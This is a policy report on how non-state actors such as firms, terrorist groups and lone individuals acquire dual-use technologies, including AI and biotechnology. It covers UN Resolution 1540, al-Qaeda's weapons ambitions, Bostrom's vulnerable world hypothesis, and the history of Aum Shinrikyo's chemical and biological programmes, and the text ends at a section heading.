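# Non-state actors and transformative dual-use technology: firms, terrorist groups and the limits of state control

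## Who counts as a non-state actor, and what makes a technology dual-use

A non-state actor is a person or organisation that does not act under the lawful authority of a state, such as a company, terrorist group, drug cartel or private individual. Dual-use technology serves ordinary purposes but can also cause serious harm. Examples include nuclear reactors, laboratory machines that make DNA, and small drones. Private firms now develop much of the most powerful dual-use technology, above all in artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology, and people who would use it for violence could obtain some of it.

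Governments once had more control over dual-use technology. In *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, the arms control specialist Elisa Harris (2016) points out that nuclear technology began in military programmes and national governments remained the main actors in it, while biological and information technology began in civilian life. She counted fifteen countries with plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. By contrast, anyone with a computer can in principle write a cyber weapon.

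### The definition in Resolution 1540

UN Security Council *Resolution 1540* (2004) obliges all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. A note in the text defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" when conducting activities that the resolution covers. This definition applies only to that resolution, so anyone who uses it for AI or drones is extending it beyond its stated scope.

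For Christer Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the key element in defining a non-state actor is whether a state has legally authorised the activity. Motive is irrelevant, so a smuggling network that works for profit and a terrorist organisation with a political cause both count. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, observes that the resolution does not depend on any definition of "terrorist", so the Council avoided an old dispute over the term.

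It is less clear how the wording applies to firms. If the test is legal authorisation, a company with an export licence arguably falls outside the definition for the shipment that the licence covers. The legal scholar Machiko Kanetake, in *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security*, reads the term as broad enough to cover every actor that is not a state, including private companies and research institutes. The wider reading is more useful for technology because a licence permits a firm to pursue its own business but does not make it an arm of the government.

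A category this wide needs dividing up.

| Kind of actor | Usual aim | Resources | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Profit, sometimes with a declared mission | From a handful of people to budgets larger than a small state's | Lawful; it can own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits |
| Terrorist organisation | Political or religious change through violence | Usually modest, with few technical specialists | Criminal under most national laws |
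| Criminal group | Money, and freedom from interference | Sometimes very large, including smuggling routes | Unlawful, often behind a lawful company |
| Lone individual | Grievance, ideology, money or curiosity | One person's skill and savings, plus whatever access a job gives | An ordinary citizen until he or she breaks the law |
| State-backed proxy | Its own cause, combined with its patron's | Weapons, money and training from a government | Outside the patron's official forces; the patron may deny the link |

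Real groups often fit more than one of these rows. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), an insurgent movement, used submarines to smuggle drugs. *The Non-State Dimension of Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* (Ackerman, 2019) describes how their captains asked commanders by satellite whether to scuttle a vessel that was about to be caught. It also reports analyses in which skilled criminals obtain nuclear material and pass it to extremists for money. Experts at a 2011 workshop called the definition of non-state actor "particularly fuzzy" and advised against treating criminal and terrorist networks separately, according to the Nautilus Institute's summary, *Legal Cooperation to Control Non-State Nuclear proliferation* (2011).

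### Hard cases

Under the Council's wording, whether someone is a non-state actor depends on the particular activity, so the same person can act for a state in one transaction and as a non-state actor in the next.

A weapons scientist employed by a government acts with the state's authority in the laboratory, but not when selling designs abroad without permission. Ahlström therefore counts the private supply network of the Pakistani nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan as a non-state actor. The lack of authority can be hard to prove, because senior officials may have approved or tolerated a sale that their government later disowns.

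Owning a company gives a government the power to direct it, but does not show that the government authorised a particular deal. A state-owned company acts under state authority when it sells a reactor with ministers' approval, but not when one of its managers sells parts to a broker without recording the sale.

Private firms under military contract are harder to classify. Harris gives the example of biodefence research that a government agency pays for and a private facility carries out. The firm acts under state authority when it does the contracted work, but on its own behalf when it offers the resulting product to other customers. The word "lawful" in the Council's definition is also ambiguous, because the Council did not specify which law applies. If an official orders a contractor to make a biological weapon, which the 1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention forbids, the contractor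 has a state's authority, but that authority is hardly lawful under international law.

The resolution also does not define a state, which leaves the status of an armed movement that governs territory unclear. The Houthi movement took Yemen's capital in 2014 and went on to govern much of the country's north. Governments that recognised it as Yemen's rightful ruler would regard its weapons programme as a state's, while others would regard it as a non-state actor's. Ackerman lists the Houthis among Iran's proxies, but support from a state does not by itself make a group a state actor. The resolution forbids states to support non-state actors that seek these weapons, and the ban would apply to no one if support turned the recipient into a state actor. A separate body of law, the rules of state responsibility, determines whether a patron must answer for what its proxy does.

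### Why firms and terrorist groups belong in one discussion

This report groups companies that develop AI with groups that plan attacks because the main control regimes are based on the assumption that states develop dangerous technology and other states try to obtain it. The two kinds of non-state actor have opposite aims, and the shared term does not imply shared blame. According to Ahlström, the drafters of the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties of 1968, 1972 and 1993 wanted above all to stop these weapons spreading among states. He says the chemical treaty may be an exception, since it obliges its parties to pass criminal laws against private possession. Violent groups drew attention as recipients of such technology after the attacks of September 2001. The exposure of Khan's network in 2003 did the same for private suppliers.

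Dual-use technology can pass from firms to terrorist groups, whereas treaty drafters had pictured it passing between governments. What a violent group can get without a state's help depends largely on what firms sell, what they publish and how well they guard their premises.

Kanetake warns that bluntly dividing actors into states and everyone else may influence how officials tighten and apply export licensing, and so harm the companies and research institutes on which a country's economy depends. Firms and terrorists also respond to different instruments. A fine or the loss of a licence hurts a firm, which has an address, assets and a reputation, but means little to a terrorist who already expects prison or death.

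### Dual-use by item, by knowledge and by purpose

*Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* traces the phrase "dual-use" no further back than a 1993 text on weapons of mass destruction. Many definitions have appeared since. Harris divides them into those based on a technology's inherent characteristics and those based on its context or user. In practice, officials and scientists apply three tests.

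Export control law starts with the item being exported. Under European Union rules, dual-use items are goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, according to the official summary, EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*. Exporters need a licence for any item on an official list. This approach is clear but broad. Kanetake remarks that almost anything has a second use, even a golf club, and SIPRI (2021) notes that the controls also cover benign transfers, such as software for self-driving cars. Because the controls can also miss items, the European rules include a "catch-all" provision, which allows authorities to require a licence for an unlisted item in exceptional cases, as the Austrian economy ministry explains in BMWET's *Dual Use*.

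The knowledge test applies to research findings even when no object changes hands. Kanetake recounts the best-known dispute, which began in September 2011, when scientists at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the University of Wisconsin announced that they had made strains of H5N1 bird flu that passed easily between mammals. The Dutch government treated the Rotterdam manuscripts as a controlled export, so the researchers needed a licence to send them to an American journal. They received one in April 2012, but the lead researcher challenged the requirement, and a district court upheld it in 2013. Two years later an appeal court annulled that judgment because he had suffered no damage and the lower court should not have heard the claim, which left the principle unsettled.

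Under the purpose test, whether a technology is acceptable depends on its intended use. The treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons all distinguish peaceful from non-peaceful purposes, but states disagree about what "peaceful" covers. Several governments have developed dangerous biological agents to prepare defences against them, and other states doubt that this counts as peaceful. Some definitions do not consider intention. Harris cites a University of Maryland proposal that also covers well-meant research that accidentally causes harm.

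The item test suits drones best, because an inspector can measure a drone's range and payload. Much still depends on which drones officials choose to control. Resolution 1540 covers unmanned systems only if they are "specially designed" to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so it excludes an ordinary crop-spraying drone. The knowledge test adds little, because drones come with flying instructions. The purpose test separates a film crew from a cartel, but only after someone has identified the buyer.

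A DNA synthesiser builds strands of DNA to order. Officials can put the machine on a control list, but hospital laboratories can use it too, and any danger depends on the sequence the user requests. Knowledge therefore matters more than hardware in this case. The user's purpose is still hard to determine, because a vaccine developer and a weapons maker could both have reasons to study the same pathogen.

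General-purpose AI models, which answer questions and write text or computer code on almost any subject, fit the item test worst. A model is software and could count as an item, but it has no property as plain as a drone's range that separates dangerous models from harmless ones. The knowledge test fits far better, since a model can explain the findings of many fields and adapt them to a user's problem. A model's purpose changes with every request, and its developer can watch for harmful requests only while the model runs on the developer's own computers, not when users run copies on theirs. *Ethical prompting* reports that Manuel Heitor, who chaired an expert group on European research funding, thinks it no longer makes sense to sort technologies into dual-use and not dual-use. His view goes too far for export law, in which the label still decides who needs a licence, but it is fair as a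 comment on risk, because the label alone doesn't show how much harm a technology could do.

### What "transformative" adds

The word "transformative" excludes dual-use objects such as golf clubs and limits the category to technologies that can change the economy or the balance of power as much as electricity or nuclear weapons did. Nuclear weapons changed the balance of power, although Harris finds few civilian applications for nuclear technology beyond energy and research. Advanced AI could affect both the economy and military power. If it does, broad restrictions on it will be far more disruptive than restrictions on uranium enrichment ever were, because so many ordinary users will depend on it.

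A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its day, and a frontier developer is a firm that trains one. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numerical values that training produces, so that anyone can run and alter it. A model can be both frontier and open-weight.

### Acquisition, development and the routes to a capability

Acquisition means getting a finished capability from someone else, while development means creating it oneself, which takes more skill and usually more time. A violent group has six main routes to a capability, and only the last is development.

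- Purchase, openly or through brokers and shell companies. Dual-use parts could make up the bulk of a nuclear weapons programme, according to Masters, and the firms that sell them may not know where they are going.
- Theft by outsiders. A stolen machine leaves an empty space behind, whereas a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place.
- Insiders, who already have access and often expertise. Ackerman singles out the disgruntled nuclear employee who knows the security measures well enough to get round them.
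- A state patron that hands over equipment or trains people to use it. The Irish Republican Army received weapons from Libya in this way.
- Open publication, including scientific papers and open-weight models. The publisher cannot call back the copies afterwards.
- In-house work, as when the FARC built its submarines and the Provisional IRA its mortars.

Groups combine these routes. A finished product rarely comes with the skill to use it well. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that downloads and commercial services provide only the technology. Fighters who train in a war zone also pick up tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing, such as how to keep equipment working while an enemy tries to stop it.

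### A formula for expected harm

To compare such changes, Kempkey and colleagues use a standard formula from risk assessment:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often non-state actors try to carry out a catastrophic attack. The success rate is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and severity is how much harm a successful attack does.

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose groups make 0.2 attempts a year, or one every five years, 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success kills 1,000 people. Expected harm is 0.2 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 10 deaths a year. This is a long-run average. In most years nobody dies, and about once a century an attack kills 1,000 people. If a new tool doubles both the attempt rate and the success rate, expected harm quadruples to 0.4 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 40 deaths a year, with a successful attack about every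 25 years.

The factors may not move independently. A tool that mainly attracts beginners could double the attempt rate while lowering the average success rate. If the 0.2 extra attempts a year succeed only 1 per cent of the time, the average success rate drops to 3 per cent and expected harm rises from 10 to 12. Doubling the attempt rate alone would have raised it to 20.

Kempkey and colleagues put no figures of their own into the formula. They judge it likely that AI help with planning will raise both the attempt rate and the success rate, and they consider greater severity a realistic possibility, though physical obstacles still limit it. These judgements hold only if violent groups get access to sufficiently capable systems. The formula leaves out accidents, which can happen at a firm or laboratory where nobody attempted harm.

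## Why few terrorist groups seek weapons of mass destruction

The attempt rate in the formula for expected harm depends on how many people want to carry out a catastrophic attack. Intent is a person's or group's decision to obtain or use a weapon, and capability is the means to act on it. Many people have only one of the two, including many chemists who could make a poison but have no wish to, and many extremists who want to but lack the skill.

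"Weapons of mass destruction" usually means nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Many writers add radiological devices, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The label can mislead, because a crude chemical weapon often kills fewer people than an ordinary bomb.

A group may want to own a weapon of mass destruction without wanting to use it. In November 2001 Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, told a Pakistani journalist that his group held chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent". The claim was almost certainly false, which shows that leaders' statements can be unreliable. Spending and recruitment are better evidence, but groups hide both. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda and WMD* lists psychological readiness as a requirement separate from money and technology, and argues that a group would need immense incentives to carry out an attack with these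 weapons.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a quiet group lacks the will or the means. A United Nations monitoring team judged that al-Qaeda's capacity for large attacks was still limited but that its intent "remains firm". The Long War Journal's *Al Qaeda expands its network of training camps in Afghanistan* quotes this judgement but disputes the part about capacity. It argues that the group is more likely holding back to protect its haven under the Taliban.

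### The argument that willing groups are rare

The case for expecting few attempts has three premises.

1. Terrorist groups need supporters for recruits, money and shelter, and mass killing would drive many of them away.
2. Groups prefer weapons that are cheap and reliable, and weapons of mass destruction are neither.
3. A failed attempt wastes money and specialists, and may bring retaliation that costs the group its sanctuary.

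If all three hold, most groups that are willing to kill will still choose guns and bombs.

The premise about supporters goes back to Brian Jenkins, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 1975 he wrote that terrorists "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead", a line Miller recalls in *Catastrophe Update*. The groups Jenkins had in mind, such as the IRA and Italy's Red Brigades, had not killed in large numbers. His *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (1976) concluded that a nuclear explosion was among the least likely terrorist threats and that hoaxes and minor incidents were more plausible. *Constituency Constraints on Violence*, a thesis by Browne, a US Air Force major, later extended the reasoning to al-Qaeda, which Browne thought unlikely to use such weapons for fear of alienating its supporters.

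Letters that American forces captured in the 2011 raid that killed bin Laden partly support Browne. Bin Laden complained that attacks which killed Muslims, particularly in Iraq, were hurting al-Qaeda's image, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Inquirer News' *In letters, bin Laden worried about al-Qaida image* (2012) describes him tracking his associates' statements and trying to keep them in line. Even al-Qaeda, then, had to consider how its audience would react. But his complaint was about Muslim victims, and he had ordered the attacks that killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001. Supporters may limit whom a group kills more than how many. That limit could still discourage a group from using a contagious disease, which would spread to its own side.

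In *Terrorism and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, Lowther similarly concludes that weapons of mass destruction are less attractive to terrorists than many writers suppose. He treats terrorists as rational actors with political objectives and compares how well each kind of weapon would serve those objectives.

Failure does the most harm to groups with something to lose. Jenkins (2008), in *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?*, wanted American leaders to increase that harm by announcing that they would discover any nuclear attempt and hold responsible any state that armed terrorists. An organisation with camps and a host government has much more reason to heed such a warning than someone who expects to die in the attack.

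### How terrorists choose their tools

Scholars have proposed two lists of the qualities that make a weapon or technology attractive to violent groups. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman published theirs in 2007. Its initials spell MURDEROUS: multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe. In *Power to the People* (2020), the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin names ten qualities of the technologies that most help violent non-state actors. Terrorism scholars have since sorted all nineteen entries under three headings.

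| Heading | Clarke and Newman | Cronin |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the tool can do | Multi-purpose, removable, reliable | Multi-use, transportable, concealable, mature, customisable |
| Availability: how easily the user can exploit it | Undetectable, obtainable, uncomplicated, safe | Accessible, cheap, simple to use, commercially available |
| Effect: what it achieves, physically and in people's minds | Destructive, enjoyable | Effective |

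"Capability" here describes the tool and not the group that holds it.

A lorry does well under all three headings. A nuclear weapon would be the most destructive option but is far out of reach. The Provisional IRA used a cheap Swiss pocket timer in its bombs, a choice that fits both lists closely, since the manufacturer sold the timer to remind motorists when their parking ran out. Much of the recent record fits them too. In 2016 a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, although the FBI concluded that their sender was Bruce Ivins, a leading biological weapons researcher for the American government.

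Nobody has validated either list empirically. Neither list is weighted, so an analyst cannot calculate how much extra destruction would make up for extra difficulty. Al-Qaeda's leaders also fit the lists poorly, because they put effect far ahead of availability. Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, called off a plan to release poison gas in the New York subway because he wanted "something better", and the hijackings of September 2001 were complicated.

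If terrorist groups prefer cheap and reliable methods, that preference steers them away from weapons of mass destruction only while such weapons remain expensive and unreliable. If the weapons became cheap and easy to use, the same preference would lead groups towards them.

### Al-Qaeda's weapons programme

Several groups have sought these weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made nerve gas in the 1990s. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq used chlorine in bombs in 2006 and 2007, and the Islamic State later used chlorine dozens of times and produced weak mustard gas. Al-Qaeda's central leadership had the most ambitious aims for such weapons of any jihadist group.

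*Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) reports that al-Qaeda paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s and that a test in Cyprus found it genuine. This account comes from a defector who told a New York court in 2001 that he had not seen the material and had only heard about the test. Even genuine uranium would be far from usable in a bomb unless it had been highly enriched.

In December 1998 bin Laden said in an interview that acquiring weapons of mass destruction for the defence of Muslims was a "religious duty". HuffPost's *Al Qaeda's Religious Justification of Nuclear Weapons* points out that he had no authority to issue a fatwa, a ruling on Islamic law. But by acting as his own chief cleric, he could pre-empt hostile Sunni scholars. Zawahiri then developed the religious case.

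After the attacks of September 2001, Muslim critics said that al-Qaeda should first have given warning, offered its enemies conversion and obtained proper religious authority. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda’s WMD Strategy After the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* describes how the group then prepared its justifications for unconventional weapons in advance. In 2003 a Saudi cleric, Nasir al-Fahd, issued a fatwa permitting their use against large numbers of American civilians. The former CIA officer Rolf Mowatt-Larssen told the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that Zawahiri's later book *Exoneration* "essentially plagiarizes" the fatwa. He noted that Zawahiri was writing about millions of deaths, which Zawahiri thought needed a different kind of justification from the one for September 2001.

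All this effort suggests that al-Qaeda's leaders cared what other Muslims thought, as the premise about supporters predicts. It also suggests that a determined leadership can try to change its supporters' minds instead of giving up the weapon.

The practical work went furthest in Afghanistan. Harmouch reports that American forces who searched al-Qaeda's compounds after the 2001 invasion found writings on chemical and biological warfare, laboratories, and videotapes of experiments with poison. Zawahiri ran two anthrax projects and kept the people on each unaware of the other. Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani government biologist, acquired equipment and set up a laboratory in Kandahar, while Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with an American degree, worked on the pathogen itself. In the summer of 2001 bin Laden also discussed nuclear weapons with Bashiruddin Mahmood, a retired Pakistani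 nuclear scientist. Mahmood sketched a crude device but warned that a weapons programme would be too hard for the group. The invasion scattered these people, and the authorities had detained Mahmood, Ahmed and Sufaat by the end of the year.

### Why the programme produced no working weapon

Harmouch credits sustained pressure from the United States and its allies, who broke up laboratories and plots and killed or captured specialists. She quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who attributed the absence of attacks on American soil mainly to the intelligence agencies. In her view, al-Qaeda had both the ambition and the technical capability. Yet she also writes that Sufaat's anthrax project had not produced a usable weapon when the invasion came, and she compares this with Aum Shinrikyo's technical failures. This weakens her claim about capability, since al-Qaeda had about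 two years of relative safety for the project and did not finish it, though nobody can know what another five years would have produced.

The leaders' own standards may have mattered too. The group could probably have carried out small attacks with crude poisons, but after September 2001 Zawahiri wanted weapons that worked on a larger scale, which the group could not make.

If pressure stopped al-Qaeda from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, the danger will return when the pressure eases, but if technical difficulty stopped it, a change in technology would raise the danger more than a new sanctuary would.

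Harmouch argues that both have now changed. In 2022 al-Qaeda published a book by the late Abu Muhammad al-Masri, a former deputy leader, who wrote that jihadists "must strive to possess" weapons of mass destruction. Saif al-Adel, the group's de facto leader, wrote in 2023 that only such weapons could deter its enemies. In 2024 the UN reported up to eight new training camps in Afghanistan. Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, admitted in 2023 that her agencies could collect less information there than when troops were present. Sufaat left Malaysian custody in 2019. Laboratory tools that only state programmes once had are now cheap.

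Harmouch's evidence is strongest on sanctuary and on the loss of intelligence. The books show continued interest, but a weakened organisation also has reason to promise powerful weapons in order to frighten its enemies and encourage its followers. Harmouch concedes that direct evidence of active work on biological or chemical weapons "remains limited". Some of her warning signs are weak, such as a shipment of uranium that British officials intercepted at Heathrow Airport in 2022 but did not formally link to any group. Research from the Combating Terrorism Center (2025) at West Point, the US military academy, also finds "concerning similarities" between Afghanistan now and before 2001, but finds that al-Qaeda probably has fewer fighters there now. Her article makes a good case for watching al-Qaeda closely but does not establish that a weapons programme exists.

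### Groups and individuals that the argument does not cover

Jenkins's maxim described organisations with political programmes. A group that expects or wants the world to end has no wider public to win over. It needs only its own members, who may regard mass death as proof that their beliefs are true. Miller recounts that the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman challenged the maxim almost twenty years after Jenkins wrote it. Jenkins himself had warned in *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism* (1977) that new kinds of adversary might appear who were more likely to act, though he did not think potential nuclear terrorists would inevitably become actual ones.

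Lone actors have no organisation to preserve and no supporters to restrain them, but they also usually lack colleagues, money and somewhere to work. If the FBI was right about Ivins, a single insider with no terrorist group behind him carried out the most lethal biological attack in recent American history. He had access to a government laboratory, which few individuals have.

Most lone attackers do prefer simple methods, choosing knives, guns and vehicles. There is less reason to expect this of the exceptional person who cares more about scale than convenience.

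### The apocalyptic residual

The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts that few actors want to cause mass destruction, but argues that their rarity may not be enough to prevent it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they stood to lose a great deal themselves. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass. He thinks it was luck that physics made nuclear bombs hard to build.

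His reasoning relies on large numbers. If *N* people have access to a weapon and each has a small chance *p* of wanting to use it, the expected number of willing users is *N* × *p*. The probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, if their choices are independent. With an invented *p* of one in a million and 1,000 people able to use the weapon, the chance that any of them is willing is about 0.1 per cent. If access spreads to ten million people, each no more likely to want to use the weapon than before, the expected number of willing users is ten and the chance of at least one is above 99.99 per cent.

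The number of willing people needed to cause a catastrophe depends on how much harm each can do. Bostrom compares two weapons that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is a single bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, though the danger from a well-funded group would grow considerably. If it is a disease that could kill billions from a single release, one successful team is enough. He calls this kind of risk to civilisation a "Type-1 vulnerability", which exists when a technology makes moderate harm extremely easy to cause or extreme harm moderately easy.

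The weakest step is assuming that people with access to a dangerous technology resemble people in general. They may have spent years in training, among colleagues who would notice disturbing behaviour, and they often have careers to lose. This could make *p* much lower among them than in the general population. However, Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog, who studied the backgrounds of violent extremists, found that engineering was by far the most popular subject among those who had attended university. Technical education therefore does not reliably filter out people with violent intent. A tool that removed the need for long training would also remove whatever filtering that training provides.

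Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His argument implies that the rarity of willing actors is a poor long-term safeguard. He does not claim that such a technology exists or must come, and he does not estimate how close any present technology is to being that dangerous.

### False alarms and their costs

Warnings about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction have a poor record as forecasts. In June 2003 the US government told a UN committee that there was a "high probability" of an attempted al-Qaeda attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within two years. None succeeded in that time, although Harmouch counts a 2004 plot in Jordan as a chemical attack that nearly did. When al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch later put chlorine in its bombs, the blast, not the gas, killed most of the victims,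 according to the Combating Terrorism Center. It also cites a survey of 172 people indicted or convicted in the United States in Islamist terrorism cases since September 2001. None of the cases involved the use of such a weapon.

Policymakers have also warned of a terrorist "cyber 9/11" for twenty-five years, as the Atlantic Council's *The state of terrorism, 25 years after 9/11* (2026) observes, but it has not happened. Hamas relied on armed teams, explosives and drones when it attacked Israel in October 2023, and Google's analysts found no evidence that cyber operations provided tactical support for the attack.

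The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran describe how such fears grow through what they call an availability cascade. People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, so public discussion makes it seem more plausible, which produces more discussion. Officials then face pressure to act, and anyone who asks for evidence can look complacent.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the most damaging example. Fear that Saddam Hussein might give weapons of mass destruction to al-Qaeda was one reason for the war and a major part of the public case for it. Iraq had no such weapons. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members. The war also brought former officials of Saddam's government together with members of al-Qaeda's new Iraqi branch, which later built the chlorine bombs. Even when it doesn't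 lead to war, focusing on an unlikely attack takes money and attention away from work against more likely ones.

Jenkins wanted an end to "self-paralyzing hype" for this reason. In Jenkins and Lauder, a pair of opposed papers, he argues that officials should treat nuclear terrorism as a lesser part of the problem of nuclear-armed states, because measures to secure weapons and materials against states would largely deal with terrorists too. John Lauder, a former American official, disagrees. The National Interest's *Low-Tech Terrorism* notes that the most alarming predictions did not come true but that terrorists had tried to obtain the weapons, which sceptics should accept.

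Twenty-five years without a successful mass-casualty attack using these weapons is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If such attacks came at random once every five years on average, the chance of seeing none in that time would be below 1 per cent. If they came once every fifty years on average, it would be about 61 per cent. The record therefore counts heavily against claims that an attack is imminent, but does little to rule out a rare catastrophe. It also reflects the technology and policing of those years, either of which can change.

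Some analysts who regard the alarm after 2001 as hype think the present alarm about AI and biology is different. They argue that the old barriers to making a pathogen are falling, and that the warnings now come from the heads of AI companies rather than from politicians with a war to justify. The first argument is stronger, because company leaders know their products but also benefit when the public thinks those products are powerful. Their warnings need to be checked against tests. The Atlantic Council's contributors on bioterrorism expect biological weapons to become easier to obtain, and cite Boko Haram's use of AI in planning attacks as a reason for concern. These claims suggest that people who want to cause mass death may face fewer obstacles, but they give no reason to think that more people want to do so.

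## Why having scientists and money is not enough to build a weapon

The success rate in the formula for expected harm depends on what a group can do once it has decided to try. Some well-funded programmes bought equipment and recruited graduates but still failed. Scholars most often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, but its biological weapons harmed nobody.

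### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing. In a bakery, the recipe is written information, the flour and the oven are materials, and knowing by touch when the dough is ready is tacit knowledge. A bakery with twenty staff also needs organisational skill, because somebody has to give each job to the right person, notice mistakes and make sure the night shift tells the morning shift what went wrong. Anyone can download the recipe and buy the flour in a day, but learning the feel of the dough takes months of working beside someone who already knows it.

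*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, an article on synthetic biology, argues that debates about dangerous research focus on who can get materials and published papers and neglect how scientists work. It supports the view of two American scholars, Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who regard practical skill and teamwork as the main barriers to biological weapons. Vogel argued this in her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) used the former American and Soviet programmes to argue that a team can gather the relevant information and expertise and still fail.

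Her later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, distinguishes knowledge held by one person from knowledge that exists only in a team. Some personal skill is unconscious, so experts may not know which of their habits make an experiment work. Team knowledge is more than the sum of what the members know, and most of it disappears when the team breaks up. Knowledge is also embedded in an organisation's working habits, so there is no sharp line between tacit knowledge and organisational skill.

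Her best evidence comes from the Soviet Union. Scientists at a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and complete, detailed protocols to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory had professional staff and government support, but it could not make the weapon until some of the designers came to work there. Even then, adapting the process to local conditions took three years of testing, and the whole effort took five years.

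The way managers treat their staff matters too. In their review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) describe her contrast between management by trust and management by tyranny. In the Soviet programme, secrecy and political interference led people to focus on following procedure and sometimes to fake results. The programme still produced anthrax bacteria by the hundreds of tons, because a superpower had the resources to succeed despite the great deal of effort that fear and secrecy wasted.

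### The rise of Aum Shinrikyo

Aum began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, practised acupuncture and massage and later took the name Shoko Asahara. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts the group's membership in Japan at about 4,000 in 1989 and 10,000 by 1995. By then the group controlled some two dozen properties in Japan and had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia.

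Asahara at first taught that his followers could avert a coming catastrophe. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records his 1987 prophecy that enough enlightened people could save the world. Later he said the apocalypse was inevitable and only members would survive it, and finally that the cult should bring it about. Bleek dates the last change to 1990, when Aum spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes.

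The cult had already killed by then. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. The following year, members killed the dead man's best friend when he tried to leave. A few months later they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the later attacks themselves, and each crime made it harder for them to leave because they were all now guilty.

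Accounts differ on what Asahara wanted. Yoshihiro Inoue, a senior cult member, told a court in 1997 that the final aim was to control the world, partly by releasing the nerve gas sarin in Japan and the United States. Shoko Egawa, a journalist who covered the cult for years, saw one man's impulses rather than a concerted quest for power, according to The Japan Times' *Aum Shinrikyo plagued by guru's whims, journalist says* (2003). The cult's other projects fit her view better. Members went to Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines, took an interest in giant mirrors that would float in space, bought a Russian military helicopter, and bought land in Australia where they hoped to find uranium.

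### The biological and chemical programmes

Aum seriously tried to make two biological weapons, botulinum toxin and anthrax. In 1990 members sprayed what they believed was the toxin from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, Japan's parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill. One member had slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

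That autumn the police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The arrests had nothing to do with weapons, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its facilities. It took up biological weapons again in 1992 and the next year released anthrax bacteria from the roof of one of its own buildings in a residential neighbourhood. Neighbours complained about the smell. The police collected samples but did not test them until after the subway attack in 1995. The bacteria belonged to a harmless strain that veterinary laboratories use for vaccines.

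The chemical programme went further. Members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Sakurai counts seven dead in Matsumoto and twelve in Tokyo, where about 5,500 people were injured. Other counts are slightly higher, such as the total of 20 deaths reported in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The police arrested the leaders after the Tokyo attack, and Japan executed Asahara in 2018.

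These attacks partly succeeded for the cult, but they killed fewer people than the lone gunman in Orlando did in 2016, even though Aum had years of preparation and a staff of trained scientists. Measured by deaths, the cult got very little for its money. The attacks look much more effective when measured by the number of injured and the fear that followed.

### Why the biological work failed

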